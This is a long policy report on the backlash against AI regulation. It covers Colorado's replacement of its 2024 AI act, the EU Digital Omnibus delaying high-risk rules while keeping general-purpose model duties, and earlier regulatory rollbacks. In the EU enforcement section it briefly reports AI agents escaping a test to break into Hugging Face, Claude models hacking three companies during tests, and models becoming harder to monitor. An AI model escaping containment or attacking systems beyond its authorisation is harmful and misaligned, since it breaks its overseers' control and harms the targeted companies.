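| Defence for companies that follow a recognised framework and fix problems | Removed |
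| Vendor's documents for deployers | Kept, with less detail |
| Notice before a consequential decision | Kept |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Kept, due within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Kept |
| Human review of an adverse decision | Kept, where commercially reasonable |

The new law also requires human review only where it is "commercially reasonable", rather than where it is technically feasible, so a company can refuse a review that is possible but too expensive. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected, unless they break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

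The replacement law covers less than the 2024 act in some areas and more in others. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it largely exempts organisations, including most hospitals, that are covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Schools may adapt notices that federal student privacy law already requires, and insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms generally count as compliant. But Consumer Finance Monitor reports that some federally regulated businesses lost conditional exemptions they had under the 2024 act. Arnold & Porter points out that the new definition of the technology can also cover older scoring tools that follow fixed rules.

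### A workable settlement or an empty law

The sponsors presented the replacement as a compromise that businesses could follow. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* emphasises that people denied a job or a home would learn the criteria used and could correct mistakes. The same rights apply when someone is offered a price or pay bad enough to limit their access to an opportunity. Companies also remain liable for discrimination. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that complying with the new law is no defence under other laws, and that vendors and deployers cannot use a contract to shift liability for their own discrimination.

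PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) goes further, describing the change as a move from regulating technology to regulating its real-world outcomes. This is hard to accept, because the main duty in the 2024 act was about an outcome, discrimination, while the replacement mostly regulates the procedure around a decision.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, criticizes the repeal in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). It argues that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements, including the duty of care, and exempted many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions. EPIC also objects that individuals cannot sue companies under the new law, though the 2024 act did not let them do so either.

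EPIC's objection about testing is much stronger, because the surviving rights help people one at a time. If hiring software rejects older applicants twice as often as equally qualified younger ones, each rejected applicant can ask for an explanation and a human review, but none can see what happened to the others. An impact assessment or yearly review might have revealed the pattern. Without one, an applicant who sues under ordinary discrimination law will have less evidence.

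Fear of such lawsuits may persuade some employers to test their software anyway. But the legislature also removed the legal defence for companies that found and fixed problems, which gives cautious companies one less reason to look for them. The replacement law is a reasonable compromise on notice and appeal, but consumer groups lost most of the 2024 act's measures for preventing discrimination.

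### Rulemaking and the unfinished lawsuit

Complaints about cost continued after the act was cut. The attorney general had to write detailed rules before the law took effect, and his department proposed them on 11 August 2026. An interim draft followed on 6 October. Under this draft, if a manager saw a tool's score and made a decision that matched it, the state would presume that the tool had influenced the decision. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives the example of a promotion tool that scores candidates. The presumption would apply even if the manager had interviewed everyone and read their files, though the employer could try to rebut it.

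In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to the draft rules on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. He argued that a trained reviewer can agree with a tool for independent reasons, so the rules would penalise tools for being accurate. He also argued that companies could not feasibly name every source of personal data their vendors use. He asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules were published, and complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of the costs.

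That last complaint is fair and applies to both sides. The Chamber's objections to particular rules are specific enough to check, but they include no estimate of compliance costs. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication.

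Consumer advocates, by contrast, warned at a hearing on 26 October against changes that would make it harder for people to understand a decision or correct the data behind it, according to The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Banks and other financial firms complained that the rules could duplicate or conflict with federal credit laws.

The department adopted its final rules in the second half of November, about six weeks before the law's start date of 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the rules expressly cover those two activities and specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

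xAI's lawsuit is still open. The April order covers any replacement passed in the same session, and gives xAI 28 days from the adoption of final rules to seek an injunction. That puts the deadline in the second half of December 2026. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) cautions that xAI may not file at all. If it does, the attorney general cannot pursue any company for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on the request. The law can therefore take effect in January with no immediate prospect of state enforcement. The order does not set out what happens if xAI never files.

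### Cost, the Constitution and Washington

Most of the important decisions came before xAI's lawsuit, which attracted attention because the repeal followed it by five weeks. Polis listed his objections in May 2024. In April 2025, Rodriguez was ready to drop the duty of care, the act's core provision. The work group published its draft three weeks before xAI sued. Even the rush in May 2026 is weak evidence of panic, because Titone, who sponsored the original act, told Bloomberg Government that waiting until the end of a session was "par for the course" in Colorado and that the 2024 act had also arrived late.

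Federal pressure is harder to dismiss because it began before the lawsuit. Scherer was already describing its effect on negotiations in spring 2025, and President Trump criticised Colorado's act by name in his executive order that December. Three months later, the work group proposed dropping bias audits and mitigation plans. Federal pressure may therefore have helped persuade consumer groups to accept a weak law rather than keep fighting. Governor Polis did not need persuading, as EPIC notes that he publicly supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Weiser opposed.

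Federal opposition continued after Colorado replaced the act. In July the Federal Trade Commission suggested that federal law might override the new version too, and Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, found that the repealed act was still central to the federal campaign.

Complaints about cost and complexity best explain why the state's leaders wanted to change the act, and why they removed paperwork but kept consumers' rights. They explain the timing less well, because businesses made the same complaints throughout 2025 and got only a delay. By May 2026 the legislature also had a negotiated draft and faced a lawsuit, a hostile federal government and a second deadline weeks away. It passed the replacement almost unanimously. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much each contributed. Cost complaints alone might have produced something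 closer to SB 318, with no duty of care but heavier obligations on deployers than the final law imposes.

### The same complaint in Virginia and Texas

Opponents of Virginia's bill on high-risk AI, HB 2094, won much sooner. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025 and called it "burdensome" to the industry, according to Arnold & Porter. Polis had raised a similar concern about Colorado's bill but signed it, hoping legislators would improve it. Because of Youngkin's veto, Virginia's businesses did not have to prepare for a law that might change, and legislators had no statute to negotiate over. The legislature could still try again, but it put off most of its AI bills until 2027.

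Texas narrowed its rules before passing them. In 2025, HB 149 replaced the first bill, HB 1709, and required a discrimination claim to show intent as well as an adverse outcome. This change is closer to Polis's complaint about punishing results regardless of intent than to a complaint about paperwork. But it also reduces compliance costs, because a company that only has to avoid deliberate discrimination has much less need to test its software for accidental bias.

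### No frontier provisions to lose

Colorado's experience offers only limited evidence about frontier rules. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) contrasts the state's approach with laws on frontier models such as California's SB 53. The 2024 act did not regulate catastrophic risk either, so its repeal removed no frontier provisions, and the work group had none to trade away or protect. It is unclear whether legislators would have kept such provisions if the act had contained them.

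Colorado gives some evidence that a backlash against one AI law doesn't turn legislators against all of them. In May 2026, the month of the repeal, the same legislature passed HB 26-1263, which created new duties for chatbot operators. According to the Colorado Attorney General, they must estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and prepare for conversations about suicide. But protecting children is a popular cause, and the chatbot law is another harm-based rule, so its passage is weak evidence of how a frontier bill would have fared.

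## How the EU postponed its high-risk rules and kept its model rules

Unlike Colorado's act, the EU's AI Act had frontier provisions that legislators could have cut. When they reopened the act in 2026, they postponed the duties on high-risk systems by a year or more but left the duties on general-purpose AI models almost unchanged.

### One act, two timetables

The Commission's 2021 proposal mostly regulated AI by its use, such as screening job applicants. That approach suits a hiring tool but not a general-purpose model, whose developer cannot know everything customers will do with it. Legislators therefore added separate duties for model developers during the negotiations. They put these duties in the same law as the rules on uses because they wanted one set of AI rules for the whole European market.

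Companies selling high-risk systems were waiting for technical standards, and each member state had to set up authorities to supervise those companies. The model rules needed a code of practice and one enforcer, the Commission's AI Office. The duties on model developers began on 2 August 2025. The duties on stand-alone high-risk systems were due a year later, and those on AI in regulated products a year after that. The Commission could not investigate or fine model developers until 2 August 2026, so for the first year it had to rely on their cooperation.

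The model duties have two levels. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, describe the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks these developers must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence. Only this second level resembles a frontier rule like SB 53, and only loosely, because the list also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

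Independent experts wrote the code of practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the model duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

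### From a floating date to a fixed one

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. It was part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules, including those on companies' sustainability reporting.

According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI*, the proposal would apply the high-risk duties after a transitional period, which would begin once the Commission decided that standards, specifications or guidelines were ready. Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that the duties would start at most 16 months later than planned, even if the standards never came.

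A floating date makes sense if the standards are the problem, but it is hard to plan around. A vendor of hiring software would not have known whether to finish its documentation by early or late 2027. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that, for this reason, a package intended to simplify the rules could make them more complex. The European Parliament accepted a delay but rejected tying it to a Commission decision, and the final text has fixed dates.

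Legislators postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the longest delay that the Commission's proposal would have allowed. Setting this date gave companies certainty but ended the chance that job applicants would benefit from the duties sooner.

The amendments also had to take effect before 2 August 2026, when the original high-risk duties would otherwise have applied. Mondaq reports that the negotiators failed to reach a deal expected in late April because they disagreed about AI in regulated products. They reached one in May, and the text that the European Parliament (2026) adopted on 16 June became the final law. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

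### What moved, what was added and what stayed

The table compares the original Act with the European Union's amending regulation.

| Provision | Original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| **Moved** | | |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
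| **Added** | | |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | From 2 December 2026 |
| AI Office's authority over AI systems | Narrower | Sole enforcer for most systems that a company builds on its own model, and for AI in very large platforms and search engines |
| **Stayed** | | |
| General-purpose model duties | From 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
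| Commission's power to enforce them | From 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay also exempts more systems, because the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without a conformity assessment. Under the original date, only tools on the market before August 2026 would have been exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

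The regulation also narrows some duties. The main high-risk regime no longer covers machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. AI that only provides convenience or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. Companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue get simpler paperwork, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

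Legislators rejected some of the Commission's cuts. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that fall in a high-risk category but that they consider harmless. The final regulation keeps the requirement but shortens the form. Without registration, outsiders would have had trouble finding out which vendors had exempted themselves.

The additions make it hard to describe the Omnibus as plain deregulation. The new ban covers systems intended to make the prohibited images, as well as systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Legislators added this harm-based rule in the same law that postponed the other harm-based rules.

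The AI Office's new role makes the two kinds of rule overlap more. If a laboratory sells hiring software built on its own model, the AI Office will supervise both. It can inspect the laboratory's European premises, order access to the software and impose daily penalties. A national authority will usually supervise vendors that build their software on someone else's model.

Only one provision changed in the chapter on models. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal implementing act and must publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Developers can still rely on a code that is found adequate.

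### Missing standards and competitiveness

Officials and legislators gave two reasons for changing the high-risk rules. The first was that nobody was ready for them. The regulation justifies the new dates by citing delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities, which risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". The second was competitiveness, the worry that regulatory burdens would hold European companies back. The regulation mentions competitiveness when it asks for joint standards for companies that must follow both the AI Act and product-safety law, but not when it explains the new dates.

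Readiness and competitiveness both involve money, but only competitiveness is an argument against the cost of the duties themselves. Waiting for the standards addresses readiness by saving vendors from rushed or wasted work, but they still have to pay to assess and document their software. Someone worried about competitiveness should therefore want lighter duties even if every standard is finished. Colorado's businesses mostly complained about the cost of the duties themselves.

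The outcome fits the readiness argument better. Providers of hiring software will still have the same main duties, only later. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted by The Decoder, considered the August 2026 deadline practically impossible to meet. The relief for mid-sized companies and machinery makers looks more like a response to concerns about competitiveness.

Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, wanted deeper cuts. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only bought time. Her criticism suggests that the Omnibus, unlike Colorado's repeal, left the core provisions in place.

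But readiness doesn't explain everything. If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them in December 2027 unless legislators vote for another delay. Companies that dislike the duties now have more than a year to ask for one. Meanwhile, the Commission is preparing for the new date by collecting comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must complete (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

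### Why the model rules survived

Timing only partly explains why legislators kept the model rules. The model duties already applied when the Commission made its proposal, so legislators could not postpone their start. But the power to fine developers had not yet begun, and legislators could have delayed it. They also softened a duty that had applied since February 2025, which required companies to ensure that their staff understand AI.

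The small number of companies affected probably helped the model rules survive. The staff-training duty fell on every provider and deployer of AI systems, and the burden on smaller enterprises is one of the regulation's stated reasons for softening it. Few of those companies develop general-purpose models, and fewer still develop models with systemic risk. The disputed estimate of €400,000 for a small company's compliance costs concerned high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models. But a small group of rich companies can lobby effectively, so the small number of companies alone would not have guaranteed the rules' survival.

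The code of practice seems more important, because it gave developers the practical guidance that vendors of high-risk systems lacked. The EU's labelling rules, which require companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to label deepfakes, also had a code of practice. These rules cover far more companies than the model duties and had not started when the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Yet they began on time in August 2026, with four extra months only for adding machine-readable marks to the output of existing systems. More than 180 organisations had signed the labelling code by then, according to Help Net Security. This suggests that guidance mattered more than the number of companies, although labelling a video is also much cheaper than assessing a hiring tool.

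Delays in setting up national authorities were another official reason to postpone the high-risk rules. This reason did not apply to the model rules, because the AI Office supervised the models and already existed. The Commission may also have been reluctant to weaken rules that it enforces itself. This motive cannot be proved, but it is consistent with a proposal that gave the AI Office more power.

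The model duties were also outside the Omnibus's stated aim, which was to fix problems in carrying out the Act. But the Commission chose that aim, and the model duties had fewer such problems because they had a code and a working enforcer. This explanation therefore depends on the others.

TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites media reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied Brussels to ease the Act, and that Washington had raised concerns about innovation and AI training. It does not separate lobbying against the model duties from lobbying against the rest of the Act. President Trump later accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", but he was responding to an €890 million fine the Commission had announced for Google under a different law, its competition rules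 for digital markets. Such a threat could still make the Commission hesitate to fine an American AI laboratory.

The best explanation for this pattern is that legislators made concessions where guidance was missing or where many small businesses faced a burden, and neither was true of the most advanced models. This supports the independence view over crowding out. Bundling meant that anyone could have asked to change the model duties once the Act was open to amendment, but legislators kept them. However, this evidence comes from one law, and the model duties differed from the high-risk duties in several ways at once.

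Legislators had finished the text by the end of June, so fear of runaway AI after the summer's accidents cannot explain it. In July, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. These incidents gave the Commission its first serious enforcement problem.

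### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine developers. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) reports that the maximum fine for inadequate safety measures is 3 percent of turnover. The same maximum applies to the high-risk duties. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, hundreds of times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

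The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The second set, the only one with a published number of recipients, concerned copyright and transparency, so it is weak evidence of how strictly the EU will enforce its catastrophic-risk rules.

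Mätzler, who represents model developers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were not so simple, despite being titled "Simple request for information". He found the AI Office very cooperative before August, but thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

The Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which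 ones had occurred in Europe. According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The reporting duty has had some effect. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them. But the effect is incomplete, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

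It is also disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think it applies only to models already on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. A company facing a large fine could well challenge that reading in court. SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it requires large developers to report on the risks of models they use internally.

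Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the office's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Under the amending regulation, the office is to receive "adequate resources", but the EU's budget process determines the amount. The Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself, and it can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

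In November, Virkkunen described investigations as a possible next step. After three months, the Commission was using its powers to request information, but it had not yet shown whether it would fine a laboratory or take a model off the market. A slow start is normal for a new regulator, which has to gather evidence before it can penalise anyone. The model duties have so far survived in practice, at least where information is concerned.

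### Calls for tougher enforcement and plans for more cuts

Civil society groups were worried about this before August, when they and researchers sent a letter urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted regulators to focus on the few developers of the most capable models rather than wait for a major incident.

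In an open letter that Uuk summarised in late November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. They objected that the strictest duties depend on what developers say about themselves, and asked the EU to check claims about computing power and test results. The objection is reasonable after incidents that the developers did not fully understand, but checking these claims would require far more than 36 people.

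The Commission's replies have been both firm and patient. According to etailment, a spokesperson said that the Commission would enforce the Act fully and that it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. An official told Soares that the AI Office would continue a "constructive dialogue" with developers. The Commission can do both as long as the companies answer honestly and fix the problems it finds.

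Virkkunen told critics of the high-risk delay that "this is not about backing down from the rules". She is mostly right about the content of the duties. But people rejected by biased software before December 2027 will not have the Act's protection, and some will lack it for longer because of the exemption for existing systems.

More simplification is likely. In November 2026 the European Commission announced that Executive Vice-President Virkkunen intends to continue a "deep cleaning" of digital legislation (*Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*). The announcement contains no specific plan to cut the model duties and no commitment to spare them. The Omnibus already requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product-safety laws protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that manufacturers of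 regulated products containing AI can skip the Act's matching duties.

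## What happened to core provisions in earlier regulatory backlashes

Businesses complained about compliance costs long before AI laws existed, and governments responded with the same kinds of delays, exemptions and repeals. Some of these cases are decades old, so there is more evidence about how the changes affected each law's core provision and what happened afterwards.

### When policies provoke backlash

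The political scientist Eric Patashnik defines a policy backlash as widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted policy change (*Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, 2022). In his account, opponents need both a motive and the means to act on it. A policy gives people a motive if it concentrates costs on them, threatens arrangements they value, helps people they consider undeserving or ignores what voters want. The means include organisation and powerful allies. A costly law may therefore provoke no backlash if the people who pay for it cannot organise. He also finds that backlashes usually combine public anger with encouragement from political leaders.

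The grievance can be about inconvenience rather than money. One of his examples is a federal rule from the 1970s that annoyed drivers every day by stopping new cars from starting until the driver fastened the seat belt.

Policies last longer when they create their own supporters, as Social Security did among older Americans. Patashnik's *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019) examines ways to prevent coalitions from forming against policies in the harder case, where the beneficiaries are scattered or have little power. Rejected job applicants fit that description, as do small shareholders in a company with inaccurate accounts.

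Patashnik thinks backlash has spread because the parties are more polarised, American culture has changed and the federal government does more than it used to. His evidence includes 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy that used the word "backlash" between 1960 and 2019. In the 1960s the articles were mostly about civil rights, and by the 2010s they also covered health care, trade and immigration. A change in journalists' vocabulary could explain some of this. He also cautions that existing programmes are still difficult to dismantle, so even a vocal backlash may not lead to repeal.

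### Company audits after Enron

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Under Section 404, managers must assess their company's internal controls (the checks used to keep its accounts accurate) every year, and an outside auditor must then give an opinion on their assessment.

The outside audit drew many of the complaints. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, cites a study of companies that first became subject to the audit between 2004 and 2007. Their audit fees rose by more than 50 percent in the first year, compared with about 8 percent at companies already subject to it. Later increases were smaller. In GAO's sample of 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023, the median rise was $219,000, or 13 percent, and fees mostly levelled off a year later. Small companies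 pay less in total but more as a share of their assets.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, repeatedly postponed the audit for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares. Congress permanently exempted these companies in 2010. In 2012 it exempted emerging growth companies, a category for newer public companies, for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC also exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue and less than $700 million in publicly held shares.

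The exemptions grew even though the SEC's own staff had found little support for going beyond the first one. Their 2011 study of companies with between $75 million and $250 million in public shares found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection (Insurance Journal, 2011). It also found no conclusive evidence that the audit affected the number of companies going public (Journal of Accountancy).

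All public companies must still assess their own controls, and most larger ones still need the outside audit. It is hard to tell how much the exemptions hurt investors. Companies restate their accounts when they find a serious error, and from 2014 to 2016 about 4 percent of emerging growth companies, which are exempt from the audit, did so each year. The rate was 2.7 percent for mid-sized companies that needed the audit and 1.5 percent for the largest. But emerging growth companies are younger and might make more mistakes with or without an audit, and the other exempt companies restated at a rate of only 2.5 percent. The audit also misses many problems. In a 2023 study that GAO reviewed, auditors had given a negative opinion in time to only 34 percent of the companies that later restated their accounts.

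### Lead in children's products

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 banned children's products that contained more than a set amount of lead (Congressional Research Service, *H.R. 4040 (110th): Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*, 2008). It also required manufacturers to pay independent laboratories to test their products.

The lead limit was due to fall to 100 parts per million on 14 August 2011, including for goods already in warehouses and shops. Duvall, Yeung and Zilioli (2011), in *Fixing the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act*, point out that existing products above the limit would have become illegal to sell or resell, even if they were legal when made. Anyone could see that businesses would have to throw away stock, so their complaint did not depend on a contested economic model.

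Congress amended the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA) almost unanimously on 1 August 2011, while it was mainly dealing with the federal debt limit. A similar bill had stalled earlier that year after House Democrats criticised it, according to Mondaq's *Grants Limited Exemptions to Lead Limit Standards and Third Party Testing Requirements* (2011). President Obama signed the new bill two days before the deadline. Exempting existing stock was uncontroversial by then. Center for Effective Government's *Congress Passes Bipartisan Bill to Amend the CPSIA* reports that both the majority and the minority on the product safety commission supported it.

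U.S. Congress' *Public Law 112-28* (2011) applied the new limit only to products made after it took effect. It exempted off-road vehicles and most used children's products, and let the metal parts of bicycles contain up to 300 parts per million. Safety and Common Sense (2011), a blog critical of the original act, welcomed the changes as relief from requirements not based on actual risk.

Congress wrote the remaining exceptions narrowly. A manufacturer who wants one must show that the product cannot practicably be made without the lead, that children are unlikely to put it in their mouths, and that the exception would cause no measurable increase in a child's blood lead. Manufacturers with up to $1 million in yearly sales can get cheaper testing, or an exemption from testing, for products of which they make no more than 7,500 a year. But the commission may not exempt them from certain tests,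 including those for durable infant and toddler products.

The core provision survived, since most new children's products still had to meet the stricter lead limit. Congress also gave the commission 60 days to start asking the public how to make testing cheaper.

### Toilet seats, carcinogens and strained backs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, went through two backlashes with opposite results. When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it ordered the agency to adopt several thousand safety guidelines that private groups had written and never meant to be binding. According to Levin's *Politics and Polarity*, the resulting rules included requirements for split toilet seats and coat hooks on lavatory doors, and a limit on the number of knotholes in wooden ladders.

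These rules made all of OSHA look foolish. During the 1976 presidential primaries, President Ford told a cheering group of businessmen that he understood their desire to "throw OSHA in the ocean". In 1978 the Senate passed an amendment that might have exempted 2.8 million small workplaces, almost 70 percent of those OSHA covered. Congress dropped it only in the last days of the session.

By then President Carter's appointees were changing course. Eula Bingham, the head of OSHA, and Labor Secretary Ray Marshall promised to go after "whales", meaning serious health hazards, instead of "minnows", according to the Department of Labor's *Eula Bingham Administration, 1977-1981*. In 1978 the agency revoked 928 provisions, about 10 percent of the text of its standards, according to Marshall's *The Labor Department in The Carter Administration* (1981). It also excused most employers with ten or fewer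 workers from keeping injury records, which the department estimated would save them about $100 million a year.

OSHA's core work grew at the same time. The agency set new exposure limits for lead, benzene, arsenic, cotton dust and other substances. Serious, wilful and repeat violations rose from 14 percent of all violations in 1977 to about 37 percent in 1980. Business groups had welcomed the new priorities, and unions backed them despite some misgivings about losing safety rules. Attempts in Congress to cut the agency's budget failed.

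The truce did not last. In 1979 Congress exempted small employers in safer industries from safety inspections for a year, though OSHA could still inspect for health hazards. In 1980 unions helped defeat a bill by Senator Richard Schweiker that would have permanently exempted any employer with a good safety record from safety inspections. After 1978, when Carter began a campaign against inflation, Bingham managed to issue only one more health standard. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit because the agency had not adequately shown that it would reduce a significant risk.

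Levin, who had worked for the Labor Department and on Carter's workplace safety task force, called the reforms "largely superficial". He noted in 1979 that inspectors still made over half their visits to small firms, which had less than a fifth of serious injuries. His scepticism is a useful correction to Marshall, who was describing his own record. Even so, workers lost little protection when the minor rules were deleted, and the agency gained some time for worse dangers.

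OSHA's ergonomics rule, meant to prevent injuries from repetitive or awkward work, took effect four days before George W. Bush became president in January 2001. According to KMM's *Bush Administration Revokes Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Ergonomic Rules*, employers had to set up ergonomics programmes, analyse risky jobs, train their workers and pay people at least 90 percent of their wages and benefits while they were off work with such an injury.

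OSHA estimated that its ergonomics rule would cost employers $4.5 billion a year and save $9 billion a year in medical and other costs. Industry groups put the cost at up to $100 billion, according to Food Engineering. The two cost figures may not be comparable, because the industry estimate appears to be the total cost of implementing the rule, while OSHA's is an annual average. A coalition of 51 trade groups warned that "no job in America will be unaffected", according to ISHN's *It's all over for OSHA's ergo rule*.

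Congress repealed OSHA's ergonomics rule in March 2001 by 56 votes to 44 in the Senate and 223 to 206 in the House. It was the first repeal under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel recent federal regulations. Bush (2001), in *Statement on Signing Legislation To Repeal Federal Ergonomics Regulations*, called the rule "unduly burdensome and overly broad" and promised a different approach to ergonomics. But the act also bars an agency from later issuing a "substantially similar" rule, as Haynes Boone's *OSHA Ergonomics Rule Repealed* (2001) explains, so OSHA could not simply issue a cheaper version.

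The method of repeal affected which provisions survived. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107-5* (2001) cancels OSHA's ergonomics rule in a single sentence. Under this procedure, legislators could not remove the expensive pay guarantee and keep the training. In 1978, OSHA could delete individual clauses from its own rules. The politics also differed, since a friendly administration chose the cuts in 1978 and a hostile one signed the repeal in 2001.

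### Bank rules and Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter rules on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The rules included stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a crisis, and requirements to hold enough capital to absorb losses and enough liquid assets to pay depositors quickly. Critics argued that many of these banks posed much less danger to the financial system than the largest banks did and should face lighter rules.

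In 2018, Congress exempted banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets from enhanced regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*. Congress let the Federal Reserve decide which of the rules to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve then exempted them from several. The strictest rules still applied to the eight most important US banks, and other banks with more than $250 billion also remained under enhanced regulation.

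Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $212 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed "a textbook case of mismanagement" by the bank and criticised its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. It also blamed the loosening of rules in 2018 and 2019, without which the bank would have faced full liquidity requirements, higher capital requirements and earlier supervisory stress tests. Yale researchers estimated that the bank held only 75 percent of the liquid assets required by the original rule, a shortfall of $18 billion, according to Finadium.

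American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* disputes this account. It lists bad management and weak supervision as causes, but its third cause is inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening, not the 2018 law. Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* reports a related argument that the stricter rules cover a fairly narrow set of issues and that ordinary supervision was more likely to catch the bank's problems.

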